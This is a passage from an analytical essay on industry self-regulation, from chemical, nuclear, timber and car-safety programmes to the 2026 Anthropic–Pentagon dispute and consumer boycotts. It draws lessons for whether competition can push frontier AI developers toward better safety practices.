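The same two economists found much better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 factories over the same years. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define an accident as one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Using instruments again, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 factories, a 69.3 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest that Responsible Care reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

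The most likely reason for the contrast is that explosions kill a company's own workers and wreck its plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies therefore had their own reasons to take good advice on preventing explosions, and Responsible Care offered plenty of it. The programme gave them much less reason to spend money on protecting other people.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how the share prices of firms with chemical operations moved when another company had an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and once the programme had started, the loss was negligible. Barnett and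 King think that members' greater openness about their operations reassured people. We can't tell from share prices whether investors were right to worry less.

In the same study, an accident at a member company did less damage to other firms once Responsible Care existed, and non-members gained as much from this as members did. This makes it attractive to free ride, enjoying the industry's good name without doing the work that earns it. A chemical company could do so by staying out of the programme or, since no outsider checked, by joining and changing little. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, note that such programmes normally reward participants with something other firms can't have, most often a certificate. Much of the benefit of Responsible Care, by contrast, was a better reputation shared by the whole industry.

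### Outside audits

The criticism had some effect on the industry. Terry Yosie, vice president of Responsible Care, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme was taking Lenox's research seriously and had changed significantly that year. The association replaced the old codes with a single management system. From 2005 it also required members to have their systems certified by independent auditors, and gave them until the end of 2007 to pass.

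King later wrote more favourably about the programme in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business. According to King, the industry resisted the research at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and designed a way to discipline companies that fell short. King added that members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. The article has no date, but the latest research it mentions is from 2005, when the audits had barely begun.

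Researchers with more years of data did not find that the audits helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 factories from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at factories outside the programme, and could not detect an average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 factories and could not detect an effect on the probability or severity of accidents either.

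In a preliminary draft of the emissions paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), average emissions at members' factories fell from about 190,000 pounds a year before certification to 120,000 afterwards, while those at other factories fell from 98,000 to 80,000. A few very large factories probably accounted for most of this apparent benefit, because emissions fell at about the same rate in both groups when the researchers used logarithms, which give the same weight to a 10 per cent cut at a small factory as at a huge one. The draft contains hints that members did better in 2009 and 2010, but the average effect in the published paper is indistinguishable from zero.

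The audits may have achieved little because they examined management rather than pollution. A company could pass by showing that it had a system for setting goals, checking progress and correcting failures, whatever its emissions. Certified companies were also often promising to do what the law already required. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002.

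The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen 45 per cent since 2017, while those of hazardous air pollutants have risen 2 per cent. Outside auditors now visit nearly 1,200 of their facilities. The emissions figures cover only members, so they can't show how much of the change is due to Responsible Care.

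### ISO 14001 and the 33/50 programme

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, also prescribes procedures rather than pollution limits, but it has always required outside audits. Toffel studied thousands of American factories in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) and concluded that the standard had attracted companies that were already cleaner and that they improved further after adopting it. Potoski and Prakash (2005), using a different method, also found that certified factories cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues call these the two most systematic studies of the standard.

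Other researchers disagree. In 2005 King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that certification was a sign that a company was working on its management system. According to Vidovic and colleagues' summary, certification was not associated with lower emissions. King cited the same article when praising Responsible Care's progress. The praise and the finding could both be right, since a good management system may reduce waste whether or not it is certified.

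ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care's audits, which is puzzling because the association modelled its audits on ISO 14001. Selection may explain part of the difference, since a factory that seeks an ISO certificate may already be planning to invest in cleaner equipment, whereas Responsible Care's audits were compulsory for every member. Researchers can adjust for a factory's past record much more easily than for its plans. Pressure from customers may also explain part of the difference. Nash reports that in 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to have ISO 14001 certificates, so a supplier that failed its audit could lose its biggest buyers.

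The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It was the agency's first voluntary programme, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* (2007). Unlike Responsible Care, it had numerical targets, which were to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. But companies monitored themselves, and the agency had no penalty for those that fell short.

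Researchers still disagree about whether 33/50 worked. Khanna and Damon concluded in 1999 that it had reduced toxic releases. In 2007 Vidovic and Khanna concluded that it had not, because releases were already falling and would have continued to fall without it. Measuring from 1988 made the programme look better, since it counted cuts that companies had made up to three years before 33/50 existed. Vidovic and Khanna, writing with colleagues, list several more studies on each side.

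### The nuclear operators' institute

The most impressive reported results come from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. The operators had realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book about the institute that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

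King and Lenox explain why INPO might have worked when Responsible Care did not. INPO had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." Twice INPO showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down. INPO could not close a plant, but the commission's backing gave INPO's inspectors real power over an operator that ignored them.

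Rees's conclusion rests on a close study of one institution. Nobody can check it by comparing members with non-members because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so those rules may explain some of the improvement. Frontier AI is concentrated too, and one developer's disaster could well damage the others. But AI developers compete for customers, which nuclear operators mostly didn't, so they stand to gain from reporting a competitor's failings and have more to lose from revealing their own.

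### What the better programmes had in common

Reviews that combine many studies suggest that differences in programmes' rules explain much of the disagreement about whether such programmes work. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that whether participants became cleaner depended on how rigorous a programme's internal rules and controls were. The dissertation *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, another pooled analysis, also traces the conflicting results to differences in design. Weak programmes may even make performance worse. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides looked at results for more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants had performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008).

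The evidence for outside checks is good but not decisive. The programmes with the worst results relied on self-assessment, while ISO 14001 and INPO both used outside inspectors. But when Responsible Care added outside audits in 2005, they had no measurable effect. An audit of procedures shows that a company has a management system, but even a company with an excellent system can set unambitious goals. Targets without checks don't seem reliable either, if the sceptics about 33/50 are right.

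Inspections seem to matter more when failing one has consequences. Trade associations are reluctant to punish members because of antitrust law and because they need members' fees, so the threat of punishment usually has to come from someone else. For INPO, it came from a regulator. King and Lenox suggest that an independent certifier, the press or a campaign group could play the same role if it knows enough to judge individual firms.

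Customers can also push an industry to adopt stricter rules. Responsible Care told chemical manufacturers to check on the distributors that handled their products, and the distributors' own association responded with a stricter code. Nash reports that the association made outside verification compulsory and ended the memberships of companies that refused to take part. It removed three in 1995 and nine more after it introduced on-site audits in 1998. Manufacturers had been lenient with each other but were willing to drop a careless distributor. Nash had no data on whether distributors became cleaner, but found that Responsible Care had changed how manufacturers dealt with distributors more consistently than it had changed the manufacturers' own factories.

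By these measures, the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. Each developer writes its own framework and largely decides whether it has complied. The if-then commitments in the original RSP were more specific than the chemical codes, so they at least gave outsiders something definite to ask about. But if the public stops distinguishing between developers because all of them have frameworks, the leader on safety loses some of the advantage that was supposed to make the others follow.

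Even a well-designed voluntary programme may not change much. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating Without Mandates*, conclude that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation, and that any effects researchers detect are generally small. Firms can also use voluntary action to head off a stricter law. After reviewing case studies, *Resources* concluded that such programmes can cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions by about 5 per cent at most. A cut of that size is worthwhile for a pollutant whose damage builds up ton by ton, but a similar average improvement would do little about a danger that a single careless firm could create.

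## When one firm or label set a higher standard, did its competitors follow?

Responsible Care's members shared one standard, so none of them set a higher one for the others to follow. In two other industries, timber and cars, researchers have closely tracked how competitors responded when one firm or label did set a higher standard. In both, a rival could adopt a label, write a policy or score well on a known test without making the costly changes to how it cut trees or built cars that the higher standard required.

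### Two labels for the same wood

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. A year later environmental groups, businesses and other organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies forests and lets companies put its label on the wood. Members vote in three chambers, representing environmental, social and economic interests, each with a third of the votes, so the timber industry doesn't control the rules. Outside auditors check each certified forest every year and publish summaries of what they find.

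The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade association, responded within two years with its own code, later named the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The first version had less than a page of principles and three pages of suggested measures. Companies chose which measures to use, if any. They didn't have to report results or allow outside checks, and environmental groups had no say in the code. A timber company could now claim to follow a sustainability standard on much easier terms than the FSC's. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, environmentalists pointed out that Pacific Lumber formally complied with the SFI in the same period that California suspended its logging licence over hundreds of violations of state rules.

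The label with the easier standard spread faster. By 2003 the SFI had certified about 95 million acres, while the FSC had certified 17 million in the United States and Canada. In Europe, small landowners set up another rival to the FSC, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). They reasonably complained that a yearly audit is poor value for someone who doesn't cut trees every year.

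### How the industry's label became stricter

Campaigners pressured the shops that sold the wood. B&Q, a British chain of home-improvement stores, began to favour FSC wood after environmental groups targeted it over tropical timber. In August 1999 Home Depot, the largest American chain, promised to give preference to certified wood by the end of 2002. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) put the company's share of the world's lumber sales at close to 10 per cent. Home Depot described features that only the FSC label had at the time, though it did not name the FSC. A year later its main competitor, Lowe's, explicitly stated a preference for the FSC, according to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*.

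The trade association revised its code five times between 1998 and 2002. It introduced mandatory performance measures and outside audits, and handed control to a separate board of 15, with seats split equally among industry, environmental groups, and others in forestry, such as academics and small landowners. Trillium, an investment firm that lobbied Home Depot on the issue, attributed the stronger rules to pressure from Home Depot and others. Home Depot can't have been the only cause, because the revisions began before its promise. A representative of Conservation International, which helped govern the reformed SFI, named the FSC's success as the main reason for the improvements.

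Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparison had ratcheted up the industry's standards. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin's *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (2012), campaigners published detailed comparisons of the labels, hoping that retailers and governments would reject the weaker ones. The weaker labels feared this and revised their rules until they could claim to be equivalent to the FSC. The FSC also learned from the comparisons and introduced simpler, cheaper certification for small forests. Overdevest and Zeitlin think that without such comparisons the labels could easily have raced to the bottom.

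When a company joined the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) scheme, its competitors did not always follow. *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, by Lawson and Cashore, examines JD Irving, a Canadian company that joined the FSC early, partly to distinguish itself from competitors and partly because of Home Depot, a customer. In Canada's Maritime provinces, most of the other large forest companies chose ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with no rules about how to manage a forest. Irving withdrew from the FSC there before its rivals had adopted the higher standard, because it felt excluded from writing the regional rules, but it stayed in the scheme in the north-eastern United States.

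### More rules and stricter rules

Researchers disagreed for years about whether the SFI was catching up with the FSC, partly because they were measuring different things. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the SFI with the FSC's American standard on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. They separated three kinds of strictness:

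- scope, or whether a label deals with an issue at all
- prescriptiveness, or whether it sets definite requirements on that issue
- policy settings, or how demanding those requirements are

A label that requires logging companies to have a plan for protecting streams includes the issue in its scope. A label that bans logging within a fixed distance of the water is more prescriptive, and a 30-metre ban is stricter than a 10-metre one.

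The scope of the two labels was similar and hardly changed. Both began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues couldn't tell whether one was copying the other or both were responding to something else. Both labels became more prescriptive, but the FSC did so to a greater extent, so the gap between them widened while both improved. Policy settings are hard to add up because wages and clear-cuts have no common unit. But the FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's might have benefited them.

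Some differences between the FSC and SFI standards in 2016 show how a label can copy a competitor's rule but require less. The FSC required companies to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples, while the SFI asked for a written policy committing to respect their rights. The FSC required a written commitment to pay the prevailing wage, while the SFI required training on wage rules. The FSC also banned converting forest to other uses, with narrow exceptions, and the SFI had no specific policy on this.

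This resembles the simple model of two firms competing on quality, where the rival improves when the leader does but stays behind. It can also be reconciled with Overdevest's more favourable account. The SFI's biggest changes came before 2003 and concerned who ran the scheme and who checked it. Judge-Lord and colleagues studied a later period and looked only at the content of the written rules, not at auditing or enforcement.

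Overdevest and Zeitlin argue that whether a more prescriptive rule is better for a forest depends on local conditions. They also admit that most comparisons of the labels, including those behind their own argument, are based on the written rules. Evidence from the forests themselves is thin, and Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification*, wrote that it was not yet clear whether the different standards affected environmental outcomes. Across more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019, there was no significant link between forest loss and the amount of land certified by the FSC and PEFC, though local effects might not show up in national figures.

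The SFI has continued to tighten its rules. Its current standard, in force since January 2022, prohibits deforestation, and the SFI cites growing demand from customers and governments as a reason. Sierra Club's *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022) still judged the FSC superior after that change. Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes the two labels as very similar in many ways, including how they balance different interests when setting standards. Home Depot now recognises the FSC, the SFI and PEFC, so a timber company no longer needs the strictest label to satisfy one of its biggest customers.

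### Ford and Volvo

In 1956 Ford advertised its new cars partly on safety. It fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries, and it sold seat belts and padded dashboards as options. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Henry Ford II is often said to have remarked that Robert McNamara, who headed the Ford division, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. For years after, people in the industry cited the campaign as proof that safety doesn't sell.

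Ford's 1956 sales were poor evidence that promoting safety had hurt the company. Chevrolet had outsold Ford in 1955 too, the whole American car market shrank in 1956, and many buyers paid extra for the belts and padding. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold with a different campaign. But the story that safety had lost Ford sales discouraged imitation whether or not it was true, because a carmaker that believed the story had no commercial reason to promote safety.

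In 1959 Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent without charge. Amodei hopes for something similar when Anthropic publishes its safety techniques. Yet most American cars still had no shoulder belts several years after Volvo introduced its design. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader, in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, had accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The first federal standards took effect in 1968 and soon made shoulder belts normal in the front seats of new cars. Even then, most Americans didn't wear their belts until states began to require it in the 1980s.

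### Crash-test ratings

A buyer can't tell from a legal minimum which of two legal cars is safer. The US government began crash-testing cars for consumers in 1978. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, added its own tests, intended to be harder than the federal ones. It rates each vehicle good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

By 2012 virtually all new vehicles were earning good ratings in the institute's original frontal test, so it no longer gave carmakers a reason to improve. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, and many of those crashes involved only the outer edge of the car. IIHS therefore introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact largely misses the main structures that absorb energy in other frontal crashes.

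The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three did well, Claims Journal (2012) reported. The Volvo S60 and Acura TL were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. Four were rated poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. Four months later the institute tested 18 family cars. *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) reported that two were rated good and 11 acceptable, but the Toyota Camry and Prius v were rated poor.

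Carmakers responded quickly. Honda changed the Civic's body structure only a year after launching a new generation of the car, and the 2013 model earned a good rating. Volvo modified the XC60 for the test, and it also earned a good rating. The Lincoln MKZ went from marginal to acceptable when Lincoln redesigned it. At the start of 2013, only 13 vehicles qualified for IIHS's top award, which required a good or acceptable rating in the new test. In late 2014, IIHS reported that the number of good and acceptable ratings had risen steadily since the start of 2013, as carmakers redesigned some models and modified others.

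Results in earlier tests had improved in the same way over a longer period. By 2012, nine years after the side-impact test began, about 90 per cent of rated vehicles had a good rating in it. IIHS (2026) says that few vehicles did well when it introduced each of its main crash tests, and that virtually every new model was rated good by the time the institute updated or dropped the test. The cars on the road improved more slowly than new models, because people keep their cars for years. HLDI, an affiliated institute that studies insurance losses, found that by 2018, 64 per cent of all registered vehicles had a good rating in the 1995 frontal test, 49 per cent in the side test and 38 per cent in the 2009 roof-strength test.

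After the 2012 test, which hit the driver's side, some carmakers strengthened that side but not the passenger's. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* warned that vehicles with good protection for drivers might leave passengers at risk. The institute had run the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side protection, and only one performed equally well. It began rating the passenger's side in 2017. These carmakers had made the driver's side stronger, but they had improved only what IIHS measured, and it took the institute's further research to show that the passenger's side was weaker.

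### How many lives the ratings saved

*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that better performance in the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. The study compared death rates in vehicles rated good with those in all other rated vehicles, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had not changed after each test began. The table lists these estimates alongside the differences in risk that IIHS (2025) reports from earlier research.

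| Test | Introduced | Drivers of good-rated vehicles compared with poor-rated | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 34% lower risk of death or serious injury in a rollover | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash | 3,592 |
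| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | No published estimate | 185 |

The total is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the share of good vehicles would never have risen without the tests, although cars were improving for other reasons too. Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the effect of airbags and electronic stability control by comparing only vehicles that had them, but they did not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight. The figure for the driver's-side small-overlap test looks especially inflated, because it depends on good vehicles having a death rate 20 to 25 per cent lower than the rest. The 12 per cent in the table comes from a study that adjusted for both age and weight, and using it instead would roughly halve the figure of 3,592 lives. IIHS is also judging its own programme. Even so, the direction of the effect is fairly clear, because separate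 studies of several tests found that better-rated vehicles protected people better in real crashes.

### The brand, the rating and the law

Car brands developed safety inventions and set examples for their competitors. Volvo's seat belt was one of the most valuable safety devices in the history of the car, but Volvo's reputation for safety did not persuade most American carmakers to fit it. Ford's safety campaign may even have discouraged them.

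The law applied to every carmaker. The federal road safety agency estimates that half a century of improvements in vehicle safety saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. Schumacher and colleagues report that the agency credits federal standards with most of those lives. Their estimate for the crash ratings averages about 1,900 lives a year. The two figures come from different methods and can't be added, and some of the technologies existed before the law required them. But the difference is so large that the ratings look like a valuable addition to the law but a poor substitute for it.

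Ratings led carmakers to exceed the legal minimum. A good rating in the roof-strength test required a roof that could bear four times the vehicle's weight. The government tightened its own roof standard in 2009 and phased in the change over several years. IIHS has described the new standard as similar to its requirement for a good rating, but Schumacher and colleagues place it near the bottom of the marginal range. If the lower placement is right, the law removed the weakest roofs from the market, and the rating gave carmakers a reason to build stronger ones.

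Carmakers have also followed one another without a legal requirement. Automatic emergency braking was a rare option when IIHS began rating it in 2013. The institute then helped broker a voluntary agreement among carmakers to make it standard, and virtually all new passenger vehicles now have it. It halves the number of rear-end crashes. Unlike the early Responsible Care codes, the agreement covered a specific device, so anyone could check whether a car had it.

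Emergency braking protects people in the car ahead as well as the buyer. IIHS also tests whether cars brake for pedestrians, and it marks headlights down if they dazzle oncoming drivers. A tester can therefore include harm to other people in the ratings buyers use, even if few buyers would have asked about it. An AI rating could likewise include safeguards against bioweapons.

### What made rivals follow

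A common measure let buyers compare competitors. Before B&Q adopted the FSC label, it found 25 different sustainability claims on products in its stores, and some of the companies making the claims couldn't say which country their timber came from. IIHS could embarrass Mercedes-Benz and Toyota because it put their cars through the same crash test as everyone else's. Several outside groups grade AI developers on safety, but there is no standard safety test that covers every frontier model and that ordinary buyers recognise.

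Somebody with money at stake also had to use the measure. Home Depot favoured certified wood even though, according to Trillium, very few of its customers were asking for it. Much of the pressure came from campaigners who threatened retailers' reputations. Insurers, who pay when people crash, gave IIHS and its affiliate about $600 million over the years. AI developers have large business customers who could insist on a safety standard, but those customers would bear little of the harm from a bioweapons attack or a loss of control over AI.

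Rivals were more likely to follow when they could comply cheaply. Honda could pass the small-overlap test by changing one part of a car it was already building. B&Q had to replace nearly all its timber suppliers over about ten years, and its buyer Alan Knight later said the company would probably never have started if it had known this. AI developers can copy a published safety technique for little or nothing, but running filters and delaying releases remain expensive.

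A legal minimum covered firms that the competing labels didn't. By 2012 the labels covered more than a quarter of the world's managed forests, but relatively little of that land was in developing countries, where the destruction of tropical forests had prompted the effort. Producers there often couldn't afford certification and had few local customers who wanted it. In 2010 the European Union passed a law requiring companies that put wood on its market to take care that it hadn't been logged illegally, whether or not it carried a label. AI has only the beginnings of a legal minimum, in the laws on frontier models that the EU and some American states have passed.

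## Do buyers notice safety and pay for it?

Many AI safeguards protect people other than the customer. The closest evidence on whether customers will pay for such safeguards comes from products that people buy partly to help others, such as Fair Trade coffee. Fair Trade certifiers guarantee farmers in poor countries a minimum price and ban forced and child labour. These standards don't change how the coffee tastes.

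### What shoppers say and what they buy

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested whether a Fair Trade label increased coffee sales in 26 stores of a large American supermarket chain in 2008 and 2009. For four weeks, half the stores put the label on the bins of their two best-selling Fair Trade coffees. The other half used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks, so the researchers could compare each store's sales under both labels. Sales of the coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label.

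In another test, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign that linked the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Shoppers' responses to past discounts suggest that an increase of that size would normally have cut its sales by about a third. The French roast result is imprecise, and a fall of up to about 13 per cent would also fit the data. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by about 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, apparently in part because shoppers switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99. Still, some shoppers seem to have been willing to pay more to help farmers.

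Buyers appear much more generous in surveys. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar extra. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee had little more than 3 per cent of the American retail market. That share probably understates demand, because some people who wanted the coffee won't have found it in their shop. But the survey almost certainly overstates it because, as Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) point out in *The Socially Conscious Consumer*, supporting a good cause in an interview costs nothing, and not doing so can be awkward.

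Hainmueller and Hiscox tested labels about fair working conditions in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores, where most customers come for the discounts. The labels raised sales of a $130 women's suit by 14 per cent but made no detectable difference to sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 men's T-shirts. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a Michigan department store sold identical socks from two displays and labelled the socks in one as made under good working conditions. Only 43 per cent of buyers chose the labelled socks when the price was the same, and about 25 per cent did when they cost more.

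In all these experiments, a minority of shoppers cared enough to change what they bought, and most of the others either didn't notice the label or didn't mind. A similar split among AI buyers would let a less safe rival prosper. Choosing an AI model is also harder than choosing coffee. An independent body had certified the coffee label, and the coffee in the next bin was much the same apart from the flavour. AI models have no such label, and they differ in how well they do the customer's work.

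### The Pentagon dispute

The largest natural test in AI came in late February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes," potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, or lose its contract. Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million.

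Many ChatGPT users were angry, and they posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. A campaign called QuitGPT, which had begun in January, claimed 2.5 million signatures. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store that day, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

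The 295 per cent figure compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's, and very few people delete an app on any given day, so it doesn't mean that most users left. Lee gives no count of uninstalls, but if one in every 1,000 users deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, an increase of 295 per cent means that about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday, an extra loss of 0.3 per cent. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. On the same assumption, ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.8 per cent of its users, some of whom may have kept using it in a browser or come back later.

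Figures for actual use support the same conclusion. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but fewer people use it at weekends anyway, and Lee found the total only 2 per cent lower than the week before. Visits to the website fell by 17 per cent, but the date Lee gives for the comparison is a Monday, so the weekend may account for part of that too. An App Store ranking also exaggerates changes in use, because it reflects new downloads rather than the number of people who already have the app. When Claude reached the top, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

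Alberto estimated in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users even if every signature on the boycott belonged to a user who left. Alberto also considered a larger exodus of 10 million people, 5 per cent of them paying subscribers, which would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

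OpenAI nevertheless changed its contract within days. The new wording explicitly ruled out deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. One company took a stand, the public rewarded it, and a rival moved towards the same position, as should happen in a race to the top. Customers weren't the only critics, so it is unclear how much they influenced the change. But OpenAI acted before anyone could have known how many users it would lose for good, which suggests that embarrassment can lead a developer to change course even when the financial damage is small. However, OpenAI changed only the wording of a contract, which is an easy concession to make.

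### Whether it lasted

Claude kept growing after the news coverage faded. At the end of May it had 245 million monthly users and 10.3 per cent of the market, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). In early November, a ranking of AI apps by the Chinese research group 非凡产研, *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), gave Claude 8 per cent as many users as ChatGPT and 21.8 per cent as much revenue. That 8 per cent is well above the one-sixtieth Sensor Tower reported in March, even allowing for differences in how the two firms count.

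ChatGPT kept growing as well, and new users soon outnumbered any who had left for good in March. It passed one billion monthly users in May, faster than any other mobile app, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reported that ChatGPT overtook TikTok in the third quarter to become the world's highest-earning app, while Claude climbed two places to eighth.

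ChatGPT's share of the market did fall, to 46.4 per cent by the end of May, but it was already falling long before the Pentagon deal. Alberto reports that its share of the American market for AI apps dropped from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026. Most of what it lost in that year went to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, neither of which is marketed mainly on safety.

Claude's rise had also begun before the dispute. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT. Claude was 42nd in the App Store before they appeared, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it stayed in the top ten from then on. But according to Sensor Tower, Claude ranked more than 20 places lower on 22 February than at the end of the month, which would put it outside the top ten. If Sensor Tower is right, the dispute accounts for more of the jump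 to first place. Neither source can show how much of the growth since March came from the dispute and how much from better models.

The episode therefore gave Anthropic a lasting place in the consumer market without doing OpenAI much visible harm. Because the market is still growing quickly, OpenAI mostly lost customers it might have gained, which worries a company less than a fall in sales.

### A safety stand or a political one

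People who left ChatGPT may have been motivated by politics rather than by the kind of safety that matters for a race to the top. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company," which made it more appealing to many of his opponents. People on social media also cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump fundraising group as a reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

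The two companies' positions were also closer than the public reaction suggests. Altman said that OpenAI's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and Axios described OpenAI's limits as similar to Anthropic's. A close comparison of the announcements would have given customers little reason to switch. Critics could reply that limits matter only if they are enforced, and that Anthropic had shown it would give up a contract to keep its own. But many of the complaints were about OpenAI's conduct. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's stand and then, within hours, taken the deal that Anthropic had turned down.

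Surveillance and autonomous weapons are legitimate safety concerns, and users who left a developer over them were rewarding a kind of restraint. But that restraint doesn't stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen or keep an AI system under human control. A company can refuse a military contract and still have poor filters. No comparable departure of users has happened over filters or control, so nobody knows whether users would leave a developer if an evaluator found its bioweapons safeguards weak.

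The public noticed the dispute because Anthropic's refusal was easy to understand, had a named opponent, and visibly lost the company money. A 200-page report on a model's dangerous capabilities has none of these features. If public attention depends on them, developers have a reason to be principled in disputes that customers hear about, but much less reason to spend on safeguards that never make the news.

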